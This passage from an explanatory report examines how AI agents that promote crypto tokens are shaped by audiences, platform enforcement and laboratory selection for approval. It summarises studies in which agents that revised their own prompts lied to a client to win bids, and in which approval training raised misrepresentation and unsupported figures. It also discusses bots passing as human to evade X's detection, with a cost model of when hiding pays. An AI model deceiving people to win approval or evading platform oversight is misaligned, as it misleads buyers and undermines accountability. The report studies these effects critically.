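Influencers can also affect trading without having much effect on returns. *UK Finfluencers* (2025) reviews research in which influencers with very large followings affected attention, volatility and trading volume but not stock returns, except briefly when a top influencer posted something extreme. It also cites Gerritsen and Regt, who found that stocks and cryptocurrencies often lost value after influencers recommended them.

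### How promoters get paid

An influencer can earn a good living from advice that loses money for followers, because followers' returns usually don't determine the influencer's pay. In simplified form:

income = fees + (commission rate × trading volume) + gains on own holdings

People who want publicity for an asset pay fees to get it. In October 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged Kim Kardashian with failing to disclose that she had received $250,000 for an Instagram post about a crypto token. A fixed fee like this does not depend on whether the token later rises or falls.

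Exchanges and trading apps may pay influencers commissions, either for bringing in customers or as a share of the customers' trading fees. An influencer with this kind of deal benefits when followers trade often, even if the trades are bad.

An influencer's gains on their own holdings depend on the price only until they sell. An influencer who buys a coin before posting about it and sells the next day can profit from the early rise that Merkley and colleagues found, while followers who keep the coin bear the later losses. Selling to one's own followers can be illegal. Kakhbod and colleagues cite a December 2022 case in which the SEC charged eight influencers over an alleged $100 million stock manipulation scheme.

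Reputation is the main thing that could connect an influencer's income to followers' returns. An influencer needs an audience to keep earning, and followers who lose money may leave. Reputation has this effect only if followers track results and newcomers don't replace those who leave. The StockTwits evidence suggests it works poorly, since less skilled advisers had more followers a year later.

Agents with tokens often have the same incentives. Pump.fun pays a token's creator a share of trading fees, which is a commission on volume, and Spore.fun's agents held some of their own tokens. An agent can therefore pay for its computing with money from trades on which its followers lost.

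### Do language models favor the same content as people?

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT material from five earlier studies of people. The model summarized each text, then summarized its own summary, and then did so once more. The researchers ran each chain five times and recorded which details survived. The model favored the same kinds of content as the people had:

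| Content that survived better | Compared with | Difference in share retained |
|---|---|---|
| Threats in product reports | Other statements about the product | 52 points |
| Social information | Nonsocial information | 32 points |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 points |
| Negative, social or biologically strange details in creation myths | Other details | 8 points |
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that contradict them | 6 points |

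The model also tended to interpret ambiguous events negatively. If a man in the story took an old woman's bag, for instance, the summary was more likely to say that he stole it than that he helped her with it. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that the model learned these preferences from its training text, because the people who wrote and passed on that text had the same biases.

They used a version of ChatGPT from January 2023, and newer models behave somewhat differently. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, where chains of six models rewrote texts 50 times, toxic language quickly fell to almost nothing. Rephrasing mostly preserved how positive a text was, but texts became more positive when the models continued them or took inspiration from them. Writing new posts is closer to these open-ended tasks than to rephrasing.

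*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) used Gemini 3.0 Flash and chains of 100 steps. Strong emotion faded, with an ecstatic post full of capital letters falling from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale of intensity. Very hesitant and very confident texts both moved toward moderate confidence. When several arguments competed in one text, those that people tend to find persuasive kept 25% of their key points, while weaker ones kept 14%. Which side an argument supported hardly mattered.

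Whether the reader was a model or a human also mattered. Posts about anger and anxiety stayed recognizably angry or anxious in more than 90% of chains while models wrote for other models. When the last model wrote for a human, only 59% of the angry posts and 27% of the anxious ones kept their emotion, and most of the others became hopeful. Ghafouri and Ferrara think that training models to be helpful makes them reframe bad news for human readers. They used one post for each emotion and had a language model judge the results, so the percentages may not generalize.

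These experiments tested relaying and rewriting, not attempts to sell a token, but they suggest that an ordinary model writes more calmly by default than the typical crypto promoter. Truth Terminal's strange voice came from Ayrey's extra training. If token markets reward hype, developers or selection will have to move agents away from their defaults, and a model that rewrites prompts for the next generation may partly reverse that change.

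Calm writing can also be persuasive. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked about 200 people per study to read either an original text or one that had passed through the chain. Readers found the relayed texts more credible and polished but remembered fewer facts from them.

### Which findings apply to agents?

Findings about how audiences react to popularity should apply fairly directly to agents. A download count or price chart affects a buyer the same way whether a person or a program runs the account. Visible rankings made songs' success more unequal, so it would be surprising if they had no such effect on agents' tokens.

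The brief price rise after a recommendation should also occur when the recommendation comes from an agent, since people only need to notice the post and buy. RUSSELL's price jump after Truth Terminal's post is an extreme example, and it fits the finding that small coins react most.

The StockTwits results are harder to apply to memecoins, which lack the company earnings that a stock picker can predict correctly. They are most relevant to agents that give trading advice, and less relevant to agents that promote only their own token.

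Reputation could work better or worse for agents. An operator whose agent has lost people money can abandon it and launch another under a new name, which is harder for a celebrity. But an agent's wallet can provide a public trading record, which StockTwits users didn't have. Frequent posting is a weaker sign of commitment in an agent, because it takes no human time.

Human promoters mostly address people, but agents also read and answer one another. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, distinguish between agreeing with a group because it may know better and agreeing in order to fit in. Up to five of the six models they tested showed both tendencies. They warn that a few malicious users might exploit this to sway a group of agents.

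Language models may also be good at exploiting conformity. In *Steering the Herd* (2025), a model controlled how accurate each learner's private information was, while the learners also watched one another's choices. Whether the model's goal was to help the learners or to push them toward one option, its strategy was within 10% of the mathematical optimum in most situations. The learners were also language models, so human buyers may be easier or harder to steer. These learners needed a stronger group opinion than an ideal reasoner would before they followed the crowd over their own information.

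## Which automated accounts last on social platforms?

Most of the agents described so far post on X, which can suspend an account or stop showing its posts to people who don't already follow it. An agent that loses its account can't promote its token there, however funny or skilled it is. The platform therefore filters agents before the market does, and the traits that keep an account running may not be the ones that buyers like.

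### Social bots before and after ChatGPT

Social bots are social media accounts that software controls at least in part. For years most of them did simple jobs, such as sending spam or repeating a message until it looked popular. A bot doing these jobs may post more than a person could, return repeatedly to the same targets, or act in step with other bots. Detection tools look for these signs in single accounts, or for groups of accounts that behave too much alike.

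Language models also let bots write like people. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, described an early case on Twitter (now X). They searched for "as an ai language model", a phrase from ChatGPT's standard refusals that careless operators had let their bots post. Most accounts that used the phrase probably belonged to people quoting ChatGPT, but the researchers found 1,140 that kept linking to the same three suspicious news sites. They named this botnet fox8 after one of the sites.

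Individually, these accounts looked ordinary. They had 74 followers on average, posted stolen selfies, and mixed original posts with replies and reposts. Only about 3% of their posts linked to the three sites. They were easier to spot as a group because they followed one another, and any two were about twelve times as likely to have exchanged replies as two accounts from a comparison group that had also posted the phrase. Most of what they amplified was about cryptocurrency.

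Botometer, a widely used detection tool, rated nearly all of the bots as human. A text detector from OpenAI did fairly well on a test set with equal numbers of bots and people. But when Yang and Menczer ran it on 1,986 random accounts, it flagged 815, and only a few of the 250 highest-scoring accounts looked suspicious on inspection.

This problem is hard to avoid when bots are rare. Suppose 2% of accounts are bots, and a detector catches 85% of bots but wrongly flags 15% of people. Among 10,000 accounts, it flags 170 bots and 1,470 people. If a platform suspended every flagged account, about nine in ten of the suspended accounts would belong to people.

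We can't tell from the Fox8 botnet which bots last longest, because researchers found it through its operator's mistakes. Their search would have missed bots run by more careful operators. The researchers also didn't test whether the posts sold anything.

### Who was posting on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a forum that opened in late January 2026, was supposed to admit only AI agents. Its accounts debated their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and posted manifestos against humanity. A memecoin rose 1,800% on the idea that the agents were sentient. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to work out how much of this came from agents acting alone. The first version of the study covered 91,792 posts and 405,707 comments from 22,020 agents. An extended version five days later covered 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents.

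The method relies on when accounts post. Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes each agent at scheduled times, at least four hours apart, to read the site and perhaps post. A person can also tell an agent to post at any moment, which makes its posting less regular. Li measured this regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours give about 0.1. Gaps of half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 15 hours have the same average but give about 1.5.

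Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. In the first version, which covered fewer days and required only three posts, the shares were 26.5% and 36.8%.

A security failure took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours at the start of February, and the restart cancelled every agent's login credentials. The outage served as a natural experiment, an accident that separates groups much as an experimenter would. No agent could return until a person restored its access, so agents under close human attention should have come back first. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

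However, the shutdown alone may have produced that result. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, with twenty such gaps and one of 44 hours, has a coefficient of 1.4, which puts it in the human-influenced group. Every account that was active before the shutdown and returned quickly would have this long gap, and the first version mentions no correction for it. The extended version also contradicts itself. It reports in one passage that human-influenced agents returned first, but in another that 47.9% of accounts posting from 3 to 6 February were regular, which it attributes to scheduled agents resuming before people did.

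Li's best-known finding is that none of six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous agent. The evidence for this is limited because only four of the six first posters had posted enough for Li to classify them. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. Li also traced each theme to the first post with certain keywords, which may not be the post that made the theme popular.

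The security failure itself provides better evidence of human control. As Li recounts, the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist. So people probably did stage much of the spectacle, though the timing data do little to prove it.

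An agent's apparent success may be due to its operator. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), a study of 228,684 Moltbook posts, notes that people write the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. If the operator also wrote the agent's best posts by hand, a developer who copies those files won't reproduce the operator's skill.

### The accounts that came back

Four Moltbook accounts posted 131,399 comments, nearly all on 5 February. These made up 32% of the comments in Li's first dataset. The accounts mostly replied to new posts with few votes, about 12 minutes after publication, when a comment is easy to see. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li infers that one person ran all four accounts. The timing supports this, although their comments were more varied than usual.

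Their share then fell to 0.5%. Li's summary attributes the drop to the platform's intervention, but the operator may have stopped. Other accounts soon began doing the same, including one that posted 6,705 comments about three seconds apart. *When Agents Talk* describes two spam campaigns on the site that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. An operator who can post this much in a day has little need for a long-lasting account.

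The shutdown also changed who was posting. Promotional posts rose from 20.1% of the total before it to 28.0% just after, while casual chat fell by more than half. Li suggests that people with something to sell made the effort to reconnect first. Of 629 accounts that had looked autonomous early on, 474 posted nothing in the later period. Without the same figure for the irregular accounts, we can't tell whether autonomous agents were more likely to stop posting. But if a reset requires the owner's help, an agent whose owner has lost interest can't return.

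*When Agents Talk* reports that among Moltbook posts with more than 50 comments, discussions of identity and philosophy drew more engagement on average than technical ones. But engagement there may be a poor measure of quality. *Form Without Function* (2026) finds that votes on Moltbook carry little signal and that much of the engagement is automatic.

Agents can also change without any selection. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes and then drifted away from their stated personas. *Form Without Function* reports that hard limits in the platform's instructions changed agents' behavior overnight, while agents largely ignored softer guidance. A rise in promotional posts after a rule change may therefore come from the same agents behaving differently.

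### X's rules as a filter

X's written rules allow bots that identify themselves. Its *Developer Guidelines* require an automated account to carry an "Automated" label, name its operator and link to an account that a human manages, so an agent without a human operator cannot comply. The April 2026 version of X's *Automation rules* forbids unsolicited automated replies and requires written approval for any bot that replies with AI-generated text.

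X's *Authenticity* (2025) policy bans deceptive personas, groups of accounts that boost one another, and paid engagement. X may suspend accounts that break these rules or hide their posts from search and recommendations. An agent whose posts are hidden keeps its account but loses most of its power to move a price. Hu and Rong list the policy among the ways X could shut down Spore.fun's agents, and describe it as new in April 2025. But X's *California Terms of Service Report* says the policy merged existing rules without changing their language, so there is little reason to expect that which bots survived changed that month.

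Later changes were more forceful. In February 2026, X began to block automated replies through its API, the official channel for software, unless the author of the original post had mentioned or quoted the bot. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, called the plan "Operation Kill the bots". X then cut the daily limit for accounts that don't pay from 2,400 posts to 50 posts and 200 replies, according to Engadget's *X accounts are limited to 50 posts and 200 replies a day*. The old limit was still in place on 5 May 2026, according to heise online's *X: Unverified users may only post 50 times per day*.

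Spore.fun's founding agent shows why the February rule matters more than the new limits. If Hu and Rong's sample covers four full months, the agent averaged about 8 original posts and 136 replies a day, which even the new limits allow. But under the February rule, it could have sent those replies through the API only to people who had already addressed it.

The reply rule favors agents that are already famous, because strangers mention them. A new agent can no longer get noticed by using the API to reply uninvited to well-known people, so it depends more on luck, an introduction from someone prominent, or an operator who types the replies. The posting limit favors operators who pay. Neither rule rewards an agent for being more truthful or more competent.

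### When posts earned tokens

Until January 2026, X also hosted a more direct test of rewarding attention. InfoFi ("information finance") apps paid people in crypto tokens to post about crypto projects. Kaito ran the best-known scheme, Yaps. On 15 January X cut off these apps' access to its API. The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026) quotes Bier's complaint that the apps had caused a "tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam". He expected X to improve "once the bots realize they're not getting paid anymore".

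Spirkovski reports in *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform* that bots produced 7.75 million crypto posts on 9 January, a rise of 1,224%. If the comparison is with a normal day, bots usually produced about 585,000. The article attributes the rise to InfoFi rewards, but a one-day spike can have other causes, and bot detection is error-prone, as fox8 showed.

Although the numbers are unclear, operators clearly have an incentive to post more. A language model can write another post for almost nothing, so any payment above that cost makes another post profitable. A scheme can try to pay only for posts that people like, but this gives operators a reason to fake approval.

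The ban quickly led Kaito to close Yaps and a rival, Cookie, to end its own program (Shahid, 2026, *X API Ban Kills Kaito and InfoFi Crypto Projects*). Kaito's token fell by about 15%. Spam for money continued, however. According to Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026), Bier said in April that X was suspending 208 bots a minute. At that rate, X would suspend about 300,000 a day. Search Engine Journal reports that a later sweep removed 42,000 accounts for automating replies with chatbots, and that money motivated the spam.

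Token-linked agents have much the same incentive as Yaps users, but X has less control over the payment. X could cut off Kaito because Kaito needed its API. An agent that attracts buyers on X earns its trading fees on Pump.fun. X can't block those fees, so it can only act against the agent's account.

### Honest accounts or hidden ones?

Enforcement favors honest accounts if it spares bots that declare themselves and punishes those that hide. X's written rules aim to do this, but its public statements have been less welcoming. Social Media Today reports that in February 2026 Bier warned that an account would "likely be suspended" if "a human is not tapping on the screen", even if its owner was only experimenting. An operator who read that might reasonably conclude that an "Automated" label raises the risk of suspension.

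Platforms can also suspend honest users by mistake. PiunikaWeb reported that after the February announcement, users complained of vague suspension notices and instantly rejected appeals. One user said X had suspended an account with 249,000 followers for more than four months.

Among bots that hide, enforcement almost certainly favors those that are harder to recognize. Suppose X removes 20% of clumsy bots each month and 5% of those that pass for people. After six months, 26% of the clumsy bots and 74% of the convincing ones remain. If the two kinds began in equal numbers, X has removed half of all the bots, and about three quarters of the survivors are the convincing kind. X's counts of suspended accounts don't show this shift because they leave out the bots it missed. Outsiders also have trouble detecting it. Yang and Menczer warned in 2023 that the end of free API access for researchers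 might make it impossible to find new botnets of this sort.

Whether hiding pays better than honesty depends largely on what a lost account costs. Let an honest bot earn a dollars a month and a hidden one b. If X removes a hidden bot with probability d each month, and replacing it costs c, then hiding pays better when:

b − dc > a

In an invented example, an honest bot earns $100 a month (a) and a hidden bot earns $300 (b). The hidden bot has a 50% chance of being removed each month and costs $20 to replace, so it nets $290 a month on average. If X doubled its detection rate and removed every hidden bot each month, a hidden bot would still net $280. At the original detection rate, the honest bot would earn more only if replacing a hidden bot cost more than $400. Suspending all of an operator's linked accounts at once, as Bier threatened to do, is one way to raise that cost.

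A famous agent already has a lot to lose if X suspends it. A replacement for Truth Terminal's account, for example, would start without its followers, so the operator has good reason to follow the rules, or at least to avoid provoking X. A throwaway account that promotes one new coin after another has much less to lose. Tokens that graduate on Pump.fun often do so within minutes, so the account may have finished promoting a coin before X suspends it the next morning.

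## What do language models become when they compete for approval?

An agent that keeps its account still has to win over the people who see its posts. Its developer can train the language model on what audiences like, or let the agent rewrite its own instructions after each success or failure. Neither method needs a token, so researchers have tried both in the laboratory, where they can also measure what else changes. Lande's rule leaves open whether the traits that please an audience come with honesty and competence or at their expense, and the laboratory results help answer that.

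### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to please a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, speeches for candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news articles. For each one, they worked from a source text, such as a product description, with instructions to stay faithful to it.

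The audience was another model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages about the same subject, gave its thoughts and picked one. In the simpler of two training methods, rejection fine-tuning, the researchers kept the message most characters preferred and trained the model that wrote the messages to write more like it. The other method, text feedback, also trained that model to predict the characters' thoughts. Both methods work like selection because only the popular messages get copied, but they change the model's weights, which Spore.fun's breeding never did.

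A training run took an hour or two on one processor, so many agent developers could afford it. When El and Zou tried the same training with GPT-4o-mini as the writer, OpenAI's training service rejected the election task but accepted the other two.

The researchers then set each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new subjects per task. After text feedback, Qwen won 50.5% of the sales contests, 53.0% of the elections and 57.5% of the social media contests. Llama won 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%. A larger model, GPT-4o, also checked the messages for several problems:

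| Task | Problem | Qwen, before and after text feedback | Llama, before and after text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Numbers missing from the source | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections | Populist language | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media | Numbers missing from the source | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
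| Social media | Encouragement of unsafe acts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number with unsupported figures went from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. El and Zou report this as a 188.6% increase in disinformation. Llama's rate fell by 29% on the same task, although its posts also became more popular.

After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose by 57%, but the change was small in absolute terms, from about 9 to 15 pitches out of 1,024, and could be chance. Its win rate hardly changed. The averages come from three rounds of judging, so they reflect how consistent the judge was, not whether a second training run would have the same effect.

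The paper's abstract also combines results from different models or training methods. It pairs a 6.3-point gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are Llama's, but the gain came from rejection fine-tuning and the rise from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, deceptive marketing rose 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism. Llama's increases were 26.2% and 8.5%. Only the social media figures all come from one model and one method.

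"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. The judge looked for any number that was not in the source text, so it would count a correct figure from the model's memory but miss a lie without numbers. Some cases are still clearly bad. One article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post said 80. A trained model also told shoppers that a watch case was made of silicone, which was not in the product description. Populist language differs from disinformation because a phrase like "take back" need not be false.

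### Did the falsehoods win the contests?

Falsehoods can explain only a small part of the gains. After text feedback, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing unsupported numbers rose by 3.1 percentage points. Even if each invented number turned an even chance of winning into a certain win, this increase would add only 1.6 points to Qwen's win rate, which rose by 7.5. By the same calculation, falsehoods explain less than 0.2 points of the 5.9-point gain for Llama's sales pitches. The judge may have missed subtler exaggerations, but most of the advantage probably came from things it wasn't checking for, such as livelier wording. The falsehoods look more like a correlated response, a side effect of learning to write in a way that audiences like.

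El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, and the participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, which is very close to the simulated result. El and Zou treated the choices as independent in their significance test, but each person made about 24 of them, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the test suggests. Still, the result means a developer may be able to train an agent on a simulated crowd and please a real one. It doesn't show that people prefer lies, because at Llama's rate of misrepresentation, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have contained any.

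When El and Zou replaced the film characters with an audience described by age, sex, education, location and income, the trained models won about as often or more often, but the side effects were weaker. The study covered two models, two methods and five problems, or 20 combinations. The problem became more common in 18 of them with the film characters and in 13 with the second audience. Misrepresentation and populism rose every time, unsafe encouragement fell on average, and unsupported numbers in speeches stayed about the same. The side effects therefore depend on the audience, and neither audience resembled memecoin traders.

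### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents revised their own prompts while their weights stayed fixed. This is closer to what happened in Spore.fun, although the changes in Spore.fun were random rather than deliberate.

The researchers wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a job that neither can do on the client's terms. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder would do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say and is instructed to check whether each has promised to meet the requirements. A second copy of GPT-4o sees the bidders' private facts and counts their lies.

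After a five-round session, an agent reviewed the record, worked out why it had won or lost, and rewrote its instructions. All six models in the experiment won more often afterwards. When the rules allowed deception, the win rate of Qwen3-Max, a much larger model than the Qwen in El and Zou's study, rose from 0.12 to 0.56. Its deception density, the share of its turns that contained a lie, rose from 0.70 to 0.82. When the rules didn't mention deception, its win rate rose from 0.08 to 0.44 and its deception density from 0.52 to 0.68.

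Most of these lies were probably deliberate. In a smaller set of tests, the agents that had revised freely later identified all of their own deceptive statements. Agents that the researchers had encouraged to deceive did worse, and Gemini and Qwen missed about three in ten. Kimi described its misleading statements as "bluffing" and as a normal part of bargaining.

### Does deception win?

Ying and colleagues overstate their results when they describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy and subtitle their paper *When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins*.

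Before they revised anything, the agents were already lying in 84% to 98% of sessions, depending on the model and the rules, so the revision cannot have turned many honest agents into liars. Qwen lied in more of its turns afterward, but when the rules allowed deception, the number of separate lies per session fell slightly, from 3.88 to 3.82. (The paper's text says it rose.) Something else in the new instructions may have helped, such as a clearer idea of what the client wanted to hear.

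The starting win rates are also strange. The client has to pick one of the two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 1, but in the single-turn tests that supply the "before" figures, Qwen's two bidders had win rates of 0.12 and 0.02, and neither of Kimi's won at all. Perhaps the client often refused to choose, or the researchers counted wins in some other way. Two equally good bidders should each win half the time, so a final win rate of 0.56 does not necessarily show great skill.

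In a separate test where two different models debated each other, the win rates do add up to 1. Each of the seven pairings debated under both sets of rules. The model with the higher deception density won more often in 8 of the 14 cases, about what chance would produce.

Ying and colleagues also told some agents to win honestly and others to win by deception, using three models and ten of the scenarios. Honesty-guided Gemini won every bid, while deception-guided Kimi won 90%. But the experiment did not test a strategy that was actually honest, because honesty-guided Gemini still lied in roughly 40% of its turns. It told more than five separate lies per session, compared with fewer than four for agents that revised without guidance.

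The researchers then tried the revised strategies on nine scenarios that the agents had not seen. Deception-guided Gemini and Qwen won all nine, while honesty-guided Qwen won six. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers to new situations better than honesty does. That may be right, but a difference of three scenarios is weak evidence.

Evolutionary stability is a stricter idea than winning. A strategy D is evolutionarily stable if a few agents with some other strategy, A, can't do better once nearly everyone uses D. Writing E(A, D) for what A earns against D, this requires either

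E(D, D) > E(A, D)

or, if those two are equal,

E(D, A) > E(A, A).

To test this, researchers would need to fill a population with deceivers, add a few honest agents, and see whether honesty spread. Ying and colleagues had agents revise their instructions only once. Their client also never finds out whether the winner kept its promise, so it can't refuse to rehire a liar.

The experiment supports a narrower claim, that agents will promise what a judge wants if the judge can see only promises, whether or not the agents have permission to lie. People would probably have been no harder to fool, since two human experts who read 50 of the transcripts agreed with GPT-4o's choice 96% of the time. Buyers of a token that graduates within minutes are in much the same position as the client in the experiment.

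### More claims, fewer of them true

Experiments with real people provide much better data on persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK talk with one of 19 models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes.

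Telling a model to use facts and evidence was the most effective simple way to make it persuasive. This moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the instruction just to be persuasive, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Across instructions, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

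Models that made more claims tended to get a larger share of them wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also used machine learning to find the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions. These produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. Each conversation therefore contained about 6.6 inaccurate claims instead of 0.9, but also 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7.

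One part of the study resembles selection by an audience. The researchers trained a model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the same chatbots to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but didn't make them more persuasive. So training on what worked before doesn't always make a model less accurate.

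When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This fits the calculation from El and Zou's data. In both cases, false claims look like a side effect of trying hard to persuade rather than the main reason a model succeeds.

False claims can spread without helping the speaker, however, if listeners don't penalize them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that people could barely detect inaccurate claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the speaker had "lied or made things up". Across 13 groups of human and AI speakers, the total number of claims predicted persuasion slightly better than the number of accurate claims. That difference is uncertain with only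 13 groups, but there was no sign that accuracy made speakers more persuasive.

In the same experiments, models moved opinions by about 14 points and elite competitive debaters by about 8. Most of the gap seems to come from volume, since the models averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. A model limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The advantage could therefore be larger for agents that hold long private conversations with buyers than for agents on X, where a typical post is short and few people will spend a quarter of an hour reading an agent's arguments.

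Models also persuaded people to give more money to charity. In another of these experiments, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, talking to a model raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. But the models' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, among the people who responded again. This fading would matter much less to an agent trying to sell its token the same day than to a political campaign.

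### Do more capable models persuade better?

More capable models seem to persuade better, up to a point. In the 2025 experiments, using ten times as much computing in a model's basic training was associated with 1.6 points more persuasion. But among models that companies had already tuned in their own ways, size made no reliable difference. The reply-picking method raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A developer can therefore make a model more persuasive without improving its general ability.

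Size matters even less for single messages, which are closer to posts. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) compared 24 models in an experiment with 25,982 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. According to a summary from Bocconi University, the advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for whether a message was coherent, grammatical and on topic. Earlier tests by Anthropic found that each of its first three generations of models was more persuasive than the last, which may partly reflect improvement on these basic standards.

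Newer models may have exceeded this ceiling in conversation. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments. On immigration, talking with a model raised support for a policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive.

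Their ranking of the models only partly supports this. Grok 4 persuaded least overall, although its reported score on a difficult academic exam was about twice that of OpenAI's o3 from a few months earlier. Claude models persuaded most in both experiments, so how a company trains its models probably matters as well as their ability.

Grok 4 was the only model in both experiments, so the others can be compared with it. On the minimum wage, GPT-4.1 scored slightly lower than Grok 4 in the first experiment (11.7 points against 12.7), while GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 in the second (14.5 against 10.7). Claude and Gemini also increased their lead over Grok from the first experiment to the second. This is some evidence of progress, though the experiments differed in whom the models tried to persuade and in which direction.

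Chen and colleagues also found that instructing models to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Models that admitted uncertainty or trade-offs changed opinions less, which could put honest agents at a disadvantage. But a model may hedge more with someone who already disagrees strongly, so the hedging may not have caused the weaker effect.

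A model's ability to persuade also differs from its willingness. In Chen and colleagues' experiments the models almost never refused, but the topics were ordinary political ones. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models nearly always refused to argue for things like radicalization, while Gemini 3 Pro almost always agreed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly measured how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how well they work, in experiments on finance, health and public policy. A token market could change ability or willingness. It might favor agents on a more compliant model even if that model is a less skilled persuader.

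Results from paid surveys may not carry over to ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) is a field experiment whose title states its result. Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper cites evidence that a model's effects on attitudes and behavior can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at producing political action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) studies effects on behavior. Buying a token is an action, so the attitude experiments may be a poor guide to which messages sell one.

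### Losing good habits

An agent can also become less careful because it was recently rewarded for carelessness. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave models a tool for running code and a mix of easy and hard mathematics problems. A model lost 0.7 units for using the tool and 0.2 for answering directly. It earned 1.2 units for a correct answer to an easy problem and 5.0 for a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using if it raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 10 percentage points on a hard problem or 42 on an easy one.

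The researchers trained a small Qwen model to use the tool, then gave it a record of easy problems it had solved before testing it on hard ones. With no such record, it used the tool 57% of the time and got 59% of the hard problems right. After five easy problems, it used the tool 17% of the time and got 45% right. Accuracy fell less in the version without the extra training, from 55% to 50%. The record of past success in the prompt was enough to cause these drops without any change to the model's weights.

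No audience judged these answers, but the same thing could happen to an agent that keeps a record of its popular posts. If most of them did well without fact-checking, the agent may stop checking, even in the rare case where a mistake would be serious. This would resemble the decline of effort in Smaldino and McElreath's laboratories, except that it could happen within a single agent in an afternoon.

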